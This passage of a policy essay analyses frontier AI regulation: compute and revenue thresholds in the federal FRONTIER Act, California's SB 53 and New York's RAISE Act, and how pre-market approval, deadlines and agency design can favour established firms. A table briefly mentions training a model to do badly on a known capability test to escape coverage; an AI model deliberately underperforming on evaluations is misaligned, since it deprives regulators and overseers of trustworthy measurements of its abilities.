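The most detailed federal attempt at a threshold is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its basic threshold covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Above that, duties build up in three tiers. The bill's financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

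| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register and pay a fee |
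| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The sponsors present this as a way to spare small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and not on start-ups.

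The tiers mostly support that. A company has to pass both the spending and revenue tests to move up, so a start-up that has spent $2 billion but earned only $30 million stays in the lowest tier. But a similar start-up that has earned $55 million counts as large. If the framework, audit and fee cost it $20 million a year, it would pay $60 million over the 36 months, which is more than all its revenue but only 3 percent of its spending. It could afford that only while investors kept funding it.

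The deadlines give newcomers less time to prepare. A large developer must have its framework and audit in place within a year of the law's enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Companies that are already large when the law is enacted therefore get a full year, while a company that qualifies two years later gets 90 days. A young company may foresee that it will qualify, but it has fewer spare staff to prepare.

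According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. That seems right, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's wealth.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) uses the same 10^26 threshold but only one test of size. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic reports on their models, and large ones must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments.

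The choice of test changes who carries the heavier duties. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $200 million on AI and trains a single model above the threshold would count as large in California but fall in the lowest tier under the FRONTIER Act. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and billions in spending would count as large under the federal bill but not in California.

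New York changed its threshold from spending to revenue. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed an amended version, which adopts California's $500 million revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

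The amendments also lightened the law for everyone. They removed a required audit and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). This outcome doesn't fit the entrenchment argument, because a start-up with high spending and low revenue escaped the heavier duties and the incumbents' duties became lighter too.

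One new provision could still burden the smaller companies among the large developers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to pay the regulator's costs in "pro rata shares" but does not specify how to calculate those shares. If the regulator divides the bill equally, the fee is another fixed cost, but if it divides the bill by revenue, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay very little.

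The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. That could weaken protection in states that want stricter rules, but it would also help smaller developers, because each extra set of state rules brings some fixed costs.

### What the line should measure

A threshold can be based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much money the company has. None of these measures is both easy to apply and closely related to danger.

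| Measure | Main advantage | How a company can avoid it | Who may wrongly fall inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows before training starts | Train a smaller model and improve it by other means | Developers well behind the leaders, as computing gets cheaper |
| Capability | Closest to the actual danger | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on a known test | Developers whose models do well on a poor test |
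| Revenue | Ordinary accounts show it | Delay sales or move them to a partner | Rich companies with a minor AI project |

Lawmakers have mostly based these thresholds on compute. *The California Report* says there are established ways to measure compute, and that data centre operators may be able to check a developer's figure. Without outside checks, companies decide for themselves whether a law applies. The report warns that an earlier New York AI law left that decision to companies and had little effect as a result. But it recommends using compute only as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

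One reason for caution is that developers can make a model capable by means other than computation during training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model do more computation each time it answers. Existing thresholds exclude the computation a model uses to answer, however much it adds to the model's capabilities.

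A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In four years the same training run would cost $25 million, which many more companies could afford. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and expected 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent chance of between 45 and 148. They assumed that the total computing used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

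Those figures count models instead of companies, and one company may train many models. They still weaken a common defence of compute thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is low because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. That fairly describes the leading companies, but over time a fixed threshold also covers companies behind them.

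Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run so far. The median forecast then stayed at 14 to 16 covered models a year through 2028. Poorer developers would remain exempt as long as their training runs stayed below that fraction.

Whether that is good depends on the danger. Developers keep getting the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. If that capability could help someone build a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous then, and the legislature should lower the line even though smaller companies would have to pay to comply. A relative line makes more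 sense if the main risk comes from capabilities nobody has seen before. SB 53 covers the leaders for now, but California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks later and that the state may then need another law.

A capability threshold would avoid this problem in principle, because it could stay fixed on the dangerous ability itself. But a developer cannot know whether it is covered until it has trained and tested the model, and if the tests are expensive, even exempt companies have to pay for them. Someone also has to choose the tests, and *The California Report* suggests that the industry's own safety frameworks could help build agreement. That would use the best available expertise, but it would also let incumbents help write the tests that determine which of their rivals the law covers.

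Revenue is easier to check but is a poor guide to danger. *The California Report* advises against general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a small staff and an influential model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reduce the problem by applying their financial tests only above the compute threshold. Counting affiliates also stops a large company from hiding its AI work in a small subsidiary.

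The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but it lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator to a model below the threshold. This makes the rules harder to avoid, but it also gives officials more discretion, so a company near the threshold has more reason to try to influence them.

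### Open-weight and adapted models

Many small companies never train a large model of their own. They start with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and modify it, and adapt it to a particular job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this adaptation, called fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. Because fine-tuning is one of the cheapest ways into the market, it matters a great deal whether the law treats a company that fine-tunes a model as its developer.

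The FRONTIER Act leaves some doubt about whether a company that modifies another developer's model must count the computation used to train the original. The bill counts the original training run together with any substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The start-up has a frontier model if the original run counts, but has used only one hundredth of the threshold if it does not. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model, which favours the narrower reading, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it. SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act use almost the same words, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the RAISE Act covers them.

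Under the broader reading, a small start-up would still fall in the lowest tier, where it would mainly have to publish a report on the model and report incidents. But it may not know how the original developer trained the model or what risks the developer found. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than most fine-tuning uses.

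Publishing a model's parameters counts as deployment under the federal bill, so the reporting duties apply to developers of open-weight models even if they earn nothing from the release. The financial tests will exempt some of these developers from the heavier duties, but not a rich company that gives its model away. This is reasonable because nobody can recall the parameters once other people have copied them.

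Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is even harder to address with a threshold. The original RAISE Act covered a distilled model if it cost the developer at least $5 million to make, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law dropped this provision, giving small developers some certainty but removing New York's only rule aimed at capable models that need little computation.

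### Who draws the line

Incumbents take part in drafting these laws, but they have not acted as one bloc. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic as a supporter, alongside many civil society, labour and AI safety groups. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, another industry group, generally supported an early version of the federal bill but wanted changes to what it called the "aggressive audit" requirements.

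Anthropic's support is hard to interpret because the company may have thought the law was good policy and may also have noticed that it already did much of what the law required. But all five industry groups in the analysis opposed the bill or wanted it changed, which suggests that the industry was not seeking a barrier to entry.

When a draft threshold changes, legislators can check which companies would gain or lose duties. If a company with $20 billion in revenue asks them to lower the size test from $500 million to $50 million, its own duties stay the same, but its smaller rivals take on new ones. If a company with $550 million in revenue asks them to raise the test to $600 million, the change would exempt it. Either request could be justified, since small developers may be dangerous and $500 million may be too low. But legislators should ask for evidence about risk before they agree,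 and should be most careful when only the company asking would gain.

### Keeping the line in the right place

Someone has to update these thresholds, and companies have reason to lobby whoever does. The FRONTIER Act gives this power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public comment, but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish each decision and the basis for it, and wait at least 180 days before a change took effect.

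Because the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, an incumbent could not use this power to pull smaller rivals into the rules, but it could use it to escape them. Raising the top revenue test from $5 billion to $30 billion would free every company in between from the licensed verifier. In terms of the collusion condition, such a decision has a large S, and one official makes it. The bill's published criteria reduce this risk. The Under Secretary must include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, so critics can compare the decision with evidence about the companies it would release.

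The same limit creates a safety problem. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but when dangerous capabilities need less computation, the right response may be to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. A better rule might let the agency lower that threshold after publishing evidence of a specific danger, while keeping the money tests for the heavier duties.

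California's legislature decides whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. The final version makes it harder to change them quietly as a favour to a developer, but the legislature can also ignore a sound recommendation for years.

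Automatic updating would avoid both problems. The simplest kind adjusts dollar thresholds for inflation. Without that adjustment, after ten years of 3 percent inflation, a $500 million threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money and would cover smaller companies that nobody had decided to include. The FRONTIER Act lists inflation as a factor to consider but does not require the adjustment. A compute threshold tied to the largest training run could also update automatically, with less room for lobbying. But it would rise whenever the leading company trained a bigger model, exempting older models that might still be dangerous. Developers also might not know the current threshold, because their rivals do not always publish how much computation they use.

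Duties that rise gradually would help a growing company most. In the invented example, the law could require $5 million of compliance work from companies with $500 million in revenue, $10 million from those with $1 billion, and the full $20 million from those with $2 billion. A company with a 10 percent profit margin would then need another $50 million in sales to cover the cost of crossing the first threshold, instead of $200 million. The FRONTIER Act's tiers already follow this idea, although the steps between them are large.

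Congress could smooth those steps by giving every developer a full year from the day it qualifies as large, the same time today's incumbents would get. A dangerous model might then go longer without an outside audit. But its developer would already have to report incidents, because that duty begins in the lowest tier, and the government could already restrict the model in an emergency.

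## How pre-market approval can favour established firms

A developer above a threshold has to pay the fixed costs of compliance. If the law also requires pre-market approval, the developer has to wait for an unknown period before it can sell anything. Established firms may get through the process faster than newcomers, and they can usually withstand a delay more easily.

### How approval works

Most proposals for approving AI models borrow from the FDA's procedure for new drugs. A company tests the drug at its own expense and submits the results. The agency's scientists review them and may ask for more studies. The agency then approves the drug or explains what is missing, and a company that disagrees can appeal, first inside the agency and then in court. Carpenter (2004) points out in *Protection without Capture* that the FDA of that time never formally rejected a drug. It called the drug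 "not approvable", and the company could return with more data, so outsiders would have found it hard to tell a refusal from a long delay.

The burden depends heavily on the kind of review. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of most low-risk devices only have to register their facilities. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and makers of high-risk devices generally have to provide clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which the average cost was $24 million for moderate-risk devices and $75 million for high-risk devices.

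### Blocking rivals: the Civil Aeronautics Board

A captured agency could use its approval power to keep new competitors out of an industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, is the best-known case. In 1938 Congress gave most existing airlines the right to a certificate, and sixteen of them became the "trunk" airlines, which flew the main routes between cities. A new airline had to show that it was fit to fly and that the public needed its service. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, seventy-nine airlines applied for trunk certificates after 1950, often to offer lower fares, and the board granted none. A former general counsel of the Department of Transportation recalls on FindLaw that by 1978 only ten of the sixteen trunk airlines were left, and they had 90 percent of the market.

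*Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, estimated that airline fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22 to 52 percent higher than they would have been with less regulation, which cost passengers at least $1.4 billion a year. The auditors offered these figures as rough magnitudes, and they expected the cheaper flights to be more crowded.

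The CAB meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture fairly well. Its statute directed it to encourage competition, but it let no new airline compete with the trunk carriers on equal terms. The airlines also worked for this outcome. They lobbied for the 1938 law, and most of the large ones still opposed reform in 1977, according to a panel discussion from that year in the Cato Institute's online archive.

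It is less clear that capture was the cause. The same statute required the board to foster "sound economic conditions" and prevent destructive competition, so an honest board could have read it as an instruction to protect existing airlines. In that case, the industry secured its protection from Congress, before the board existed. The board also concluded in the 1970s that its form of regulation no longer served the public, which would be unusual for a captured agency.

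*CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) cites evidence that fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent above the unregulated level, but finds that the trunk airlines' profits were not consistently high. The board controlled fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often with emptier planes. The CAB is therefore strong evidence that approval can entrench incumbents, but weaker evidence that incumbents steered its officials.

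The Federal Aviation Administration, not the CAB, certified the safety of aircraft, pilots and mechanics at every airline, and this is the most useful fact about the CAB for an AI agency. Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas each flew within a single state, so they needed the safety certificates but not the CAB's permission. Safety approval did not keep them out of the market. They flew the same or similar large aircraft as the trunk airlines, and GAO found that they often charged less.

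An AI agency could repeat the mistake of the U.S. Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) if its statute let it consider whether the country needs another frontier developer. The statute should limit the agency to deciding whether the model is safe. In 1978, Congress made encouraging new airlines an official goal of the CAB, and the statute could give the AI agency a similar duty toward new developers.

A captured safety agency could still block a rival by repeatedly asking for one more study, and each request would look like caution. A four-month delay for a competitor could be worth a great deal to an incumbent, so S in the collusion condition would be large, and there would be little evidence of the favour.

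### Why an honest agency may still favour familiar firms

Suppose an agency approves a model only when it is at least 99 percent confident that the model is safe. It has one repeatable test, which a safe model always passes and an unsafe model passes a third of the time. Each pass therefore triples the odds that the model is safe. Two firms apply. The agency knows the first well and starts out 90 percent confident that its model is safe. It has never dealt with the second and starts at 50 percent.

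| Clean tests so far | Confidence in the trusted firm's model | Confidence in the unknown firm's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 75% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.6% (approved) | 96.4% |
| 4 | | 98.8% |
| 5 | | 99.6% (approved) |

The trusted firm needs three clean tests and the unknown firm needs five. If each test takes two months, the trusted firm can sell its model after six months and the unknown firm after ten. The trusted firm gets this four-month lead without anyone bribing or lobbying the agency, and the agency applies the same standard to both firms, since it is 99.6 percent confident in each model at approval.

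A better test would help the newcomer, because a good reputation gives the largest advantage when the agency's tests are poor. If an unsafe model passed only one time in ten, each clean result would multiply the odds that a model is safe by ten, and both firms would need two tests each.

In this example the trusted firm has earned its head start with a better record. Carpenter showed mathematically that a familiar firm can have an advantage even without a better record. In his model, evidence about a product's harms arrives gradually, and the agency continually chooses between approving the product and waiting. Approval is effectively irreversible, because a later recall would not repair the agency's reputation. Waiting brings more information but annoys the people who want the product. The agency approves the product when its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, which is stricter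 when the agency is less sure of its estimate.

Even an agency that does not mind taking risks may approve a familiar firm's product sooner than a new firm's because it is more certain of the harm. Suppose a product brings benefits worth 12, and the agency knows from long experience that the familiar firm's version will do harm worth 10. The agency would learn nothing from more testing, so it approves the product now, for a net gain of 2. A new firm's version will do harm worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances. The average harm is again 10, but one more test would show which it is. If the agency waits for the test, half the time it approves a harmless product and gains 12, and half the time it blocks a harmful one and gains 0. The average gain is 6, so the agency will wait unless the delay reduces that gain by more than 4.

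If the familiar firm's product did harm worth 11, the agency would still approve it at once, for a gain of 1, and would still make the new firm wait, even though it expects the new firm's product to be safer. Carpenter proves more generally that a firm with a below-average safety record can get faster approval than an unknown firm, as long as its record is not too bad. The effect fades in long reviews, because evidence about the product eventually outweighs what the agency knew about the firm.

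In Carpenter's model, the first product of its kind also has an advantage. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them. A second drug that works equally well can cure only half of the remaining 50,000, so fewer patients press the agency to approve it quickly. Large firms often reach a new market first, so they tend to get this advantage too. Something similar might happen in AI, since people who already have a capable model are unlikely to lobby for the approval of a competitor's.

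Evidence on drug approvals fits both the familiarity explanation and capture. Carpenter cites a study by Mary Olson, which found that firms with more employees and more past applications got faster approvals. To separate the two explanations, he suggests comparing large and small firms that have made the same number of applications. Most of the large firms' advantage should disappear in that comparison if familiarity is the cause, so capture becomes more plausible if the advantage remains. Familiarity and capture can also reinforce each other, because in his model a firm's political influence increases its advantage from entering first.

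This result limits what the usual protections against capture can achieve. Carpenter warns that even strict political insulation may not give large and small firms an equal chance. Staff turnover could make this worse, because when a reviewer leaves, the agency may lose what it knew about an obscure firm, while a famous firm's reputation survives outside the agency. Good records of past reviews would therefore help small firms.

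### Who can afford to wait

The same delay can harm a start-up more than an established firm. Suppose the unknown developer in the example spends $15 million a month and has no other product on sale. The four extra months would cost it $60 million, which it would have to raise from investors who do not know whether the agency will grant approval, and it could run out of money. A leading developer might lose more than that in sales, but it could go on selling its older models.

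In medical devices, however, the first company to enter a market tends to wait longest for approval. The economist Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than later ones. She estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

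The delay seems to have occurred because neither the company nor the FDA knew what evidence the application should contain. The novelty of the technology did not explain it. Stern looked at nine devices for which the FDA later published guidance and found that approval times for subsequent entrants fell by about 40 percent, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

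Frontier AI currently resembles medical devices more than drugs, because developers and governments have not agreed on a standard set of tests. The first model with a new capability would probably face the slowest review, and a leading company would usually submit it. Smaller rivals could then follow a clearer path through review. This weakens the claim that pre-market approval always protects the leading companies.

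Small firms sometimes want to be first to market with a new kind of product, but long reviews seem to discourage them. The trade publication Fierce Biotech reported Stern's finding that private companies with less than $500 million in revenue made 14 percent of follow-on medical devices but only 7 percent of truly new ones. The first company approved may also influence the guidance its rivals must follow. If the agency builds its tests around that company's methods, a newcomer with a different design may have to argue again over how its product should be tested.

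Rogers compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lower class, where review is easier, with similar types that it had not moved. When devices moved from the high-risk class to the moderate one, patent filings and applications rose by 140 to 315 percent, and the number of firms entering with their first device rose by 600 percent. Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most. When devices moved from the moderate class to the lowest, first-time entry rose by 72 percent, while entry by firms that already made other devices did not change.

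This is some of the best evidence that approval keeps newcomers out. Surprisingly, serious injuries and other severe events did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. Rogers attributes the fall partly to lawsuits, because companies that left the moderate class could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's rules.

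The results do not transfer easily to frontier models. The FDA relaxed its rules for established devices, such as soft contact lenses, after years of seeing how those devices failed. Rogers argues that easing review too early can increase risk. His findings support relaxing approval requirements for a type of AI model once its dangers are well understood, and the dangers of the newest models are not yet well understood.

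### How approval can help a newcomer

A hospital may choose a famous developer over an unknown one because it cannot judge their models. If both models have passed the same demanding review, the hospital has less reason to rely on the developer's reputation. The review delays the newcomer's entry to the market, but it may also help the newcomer find more customers.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does, but neither knows the product's true quality. Because the regulator can refuse the product, the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would. This reduces customers' uncertainty, so they become more willing to try products and to switch to better ones, even if the review hardly improves the products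 themselves.

Carpenter and colleagues model regulation with only one firm, and they say that they do not count all the costs of approval. They therefore show how approval could help a newcomer, but not how often the benefit exceeds the cost of waiting. The benefit is probably most often larger where customers care a lot about safety and cannot test for it themselves, as in medicine or banking. Someone choosing a free chatbot may not care whether it has been approved.

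A voluntary certificate could provide much of the same reassurance without keeping anyone off the market. But a company with a dangerous model can skip the test and sell to customers who don't ask for a certificate.

### The case for and against an FDA for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, sees control over market entry as the main source of the FDA's power. A drug company that cannot sell its product without approval has a strong reason to cooperate. The threat of a fine gives a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars much less reason, because it can treat the fine as an ordinary expense. For people worried about incumbents, this is the best argument for pre-market approval, since few other powers would put much pressure on the largest developers.

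The FDA already reviews AI in medical devices. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), it had approved more than 800 devices that use AI or machine learning. The paper urges governments to consider approval for frontier models too, but recommends putting several other measures in place first. Reviewers can measure how well a device finds tumours in scans because that is its only job, whereas a general model may be used for tasks as different as writing contracts and helping with chemistry experiments.

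In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments plus a government licence that depends on the results. They argue that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly, because it is hard to say what the product is, nobody can list all the harms in advance, and many companies take part in building and using a model. They expect that better tests and experience with lighter regulation could remove some of these problems. Poor tests also give a familiar firm its advantage in the worked example, so research on testing could make approval both safer and fairer.

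Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, rejects licensing more firmly. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls an AI licence a "golden ticket" for the companies that get one. He draws on his experience with more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters accepted duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. Over time, he writes, the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop those duties, while the licences kept excluding competitors.

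The comparison is weaker than it looks because a broadcasting licence has to exclude others, since two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, but an agency could license any number of AI developers. Wheeler himself says that AI algorithms are not scarce like the airwaves, and he concludes that people would use freely available models without a licence. A threshold would exempt many of those models, but it would not help if an exempt model became dangerous.

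He would prefer an expert agency that enforces standards for everyone. One of his examples is Tickle Me Elmo, a giggling toy that had to meet the FCC's technical criteria because it emitted a weak radio signal. This requirement is close to a simple form of pre-market approval, and it does not seem to have reserved the toy market for a few large firms. The criteria were clear, and manufacturers could test for them cheaply. AI has few safety criteria of that kind so far.

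### What counts as a new model

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer may change an AI model every few weeks. If every change needed a two-month review, a company that updated its model monthly would always have updates waiting for approval. If only a completely new model needed approval, a developer could turn an approved model into a different product through a series of small, unreviewed changes.

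The amount of computation in an update is a poor guide to its importance. A little extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Connecting an unchanged model to a web browser or a company's payment system may also create risks that the agency didn't consider in its original review. A better rule would require new approval when a change gives the model a dangerous ability or weakens a protection that the agency relied on. Developers would then have to test each update to see whether it needs approval, and a company with an established testing team could do that more cheaply.

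An agency could approve a range of changes in advance, on condition that the developer reruns an agreed set of tests and reports the results. That would spare everyone many reviews. But the agency would probably allow a wider range to developers it knew well, which would still favour established firms. If the agency published its criteria for setting the range, newcomers could see what they had to do to earn the same freedom.

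The agency could borrow another shortcut from the regulation of moderate-risk medical devices, and approve a model if its developer shows that it is substantially equivalent to an approved one. An incumbent could easily compare its new model with its old one, but a start-up could not compare its model with a rival's, because it cannot see the rival's training data or private test results. The shortcut would be fairer if developers could compare their models with a public set of safety results instead.

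The agency also needs to decide when a model counts as entering the market. The AI Now Institute asks whether a retailer such as Walmart becomes an AI company when it builds a system for its own use. A rule that applied only to sales would not cover such systems, or a frontier model during the months its developer used it internally before release. Requiring approval for internal use would cover both, but it could stop a start-up from experimenting before it had anything to sell.

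### Who has to prove what

Under pre-market approval, the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough. Two American alternatives from 2026 do not put that burden on the developer. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine a model before release. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

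| Arrangement | Who has to persuade whom | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-market approval | The developer has to persuade the agency | The model stays off the market |
| June 2026 executive order | Nobody, because access is voluntary | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government has to persuade a court | The developer can release the model |

Suppose the evidence suggests a 10 percent chance that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. An agency that required 99 percent confidence that it could not would refuse to approve the model. Under the executive order, officials could express concern, but the developer could go ahead. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge might well decide that a 10 percent chance did not show an imminent risk.

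A new developer would gain most from the two alternatives, because it would not have to wait while officials got to know it. An agency that needed a judge's agreement would also find it harder to block a rival as a favour to an incumbent. But these arrangements make it easier for an agency to be too lenient, because the public may never hear that officials considered going to court and decided against it, whereas approving a dangerous model leaves a decision that people can criticise.

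Going to court would also favour large developers. A large company can pay for a long case and hire the best technical witnesses, while a start-up might withdraw its model as soon as the government threatened to sue. Voluntary access would favour established developers too, because their staff are more likely to know the officials already and can learn informally what the government expects.

### Deadlines, written reasons, appeals and provisional approval

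A deadline would limit the harm from delay, whether the delay came from capture or ordinary caution. A 1975 airline reform bill would have given the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) 18 months to decide certain applications, and an airline would have received its certificate automatically if the board missed the deadline (Ford Library, 1975). Automatic approval was a reasonable penalty because the board controlled competition, and an unnecessary airline does little harm.

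Automatic approval would be much riskier for AI. With a six-month deadline in the earlier example, the agency could complete only three tests on the unknown firm's model, so the chance that the model was unsafe would be 1 in 28 instead of 1 in 244. A safer rule would require the agency to decide on time but let it refuse if the evidence fell short. Officials might then refuse more often to protect themselves, so the law should also require them to say exactly which further results would change the decision.

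If an agency must give written reasons for its decisions, it will find it harder to disguise a favour as caution. An agency that demands five tests from one developer and three from another should have to explain the difference, and a poor explanation would give the developer facing more tests grounds for complaint. Later applicants could also learn what the agency expects, as device makers did from the FDA's guidance. The safety risk is that developers may learn from detailed reasons how to pass a test without making the model safer, or criminals may learn what a model can do. The agency could publish its general reasoning and give the sensitive details only to the applicant and a reviewing court.

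An appeal lets someone outside the agency check the agency's reasons for a decision. Courts became more willing to overrule agencies after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which required judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to give any AI agency explicit authority to interpret its statute. Otherwise a developer could challenge the agency's definition of a frontier model and delay the whole approval system.

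Appeals also tend to push an agency towards approval. A developer whose model the agency refuses has a strong reason to sue, while the people whom a bad approval might harm usually do not know they are at risk. Letting qualified outside groups challenge approvals would correct some of this imbalance. But an incumbent could delay a rival by supporting such a challenge, so challengers should have to disclose who funds them.

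Provisional approval would help most with the start-up's shortage of money. After three clean tests, the agency could let the unknown firm sell its model to a limited number of customers while the last two tests continued. The firm would start earning revenue four months earlier, and the agency would learn from real use. The public would face a 1 in 28 risk during those months. That risk might be acceptable if the likely harm were small and the developer ran the model on its own computers, where it could switch the model off. It would be too great if a single misuse could kill thousands of people, or if the developer planned to publish the model's parameters, because the agency could not withdraw them after a failed fourth test.

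## Fixed staggered terms and protection from dismissal

Deadlines, written reasons and appeals constrain an agency's decisions but do little to protect the officials who make them from pressure. Suppose the head of an AI agency is about to refuse approval for a leading company's new model, and the company's chief executive calls the president. If the president can dismiss the agency head at will, the company only has to persuade one politician. A law that allows dismissal only for neglect of duty or misconduct lets the agency head refuse both the company and the president and keep the job.

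Congress has often combined this for-cause protection with a commission of several members whose terms end in different years. A company then has to win over most of the members, or influence several appointments over several years. The Supreme Court took away most of the protection in June 2026, so the value of the design now depends on how well multiple members and staggered terms work without it.

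### Two bills for a digital commission

Two Senate bills from 2023 are useful templates. Each would have created a commission to regulate online platforms, but neither passed. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* two days after Sam Altman's testimony. It would have covered services offering content "primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which probably includes chatbots. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wrote the second bill, which Warren's office announced that July in *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023).

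| | Bennet bill | Graham-Warren bill |
|---|---|---|
| Seats and terms | Five seats, five-year terms | Five seats, five-year terms |
| Length of the first terms | Five years for everyone | One, two, three, four and five years |
| Grounds for dismissal | None stated | Neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Party balance | At most three members from one party | At most three members from one party |
| Quorum | Three members | Three members |

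The Bennet bill doesn't stagger the commissioners' terms. If the Senate confirmed the first five together, their terms would end together. Anyone who filled a vacancy would serve only the rest of the predecessor's term, so later departures would not spread the terms out. The president in office when the terms expired could choose the whole commission. The bill does stagger the terms of an 18-member council that would draft codes of conduct, but the council would only make recommendations.

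The lack of protection from dismissal was less strange in 2023 than it looks now. The statute that created the Federal Communications Commission doesn't include it either. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, explains that earlier presidents assumed a fixed term implied this protection.

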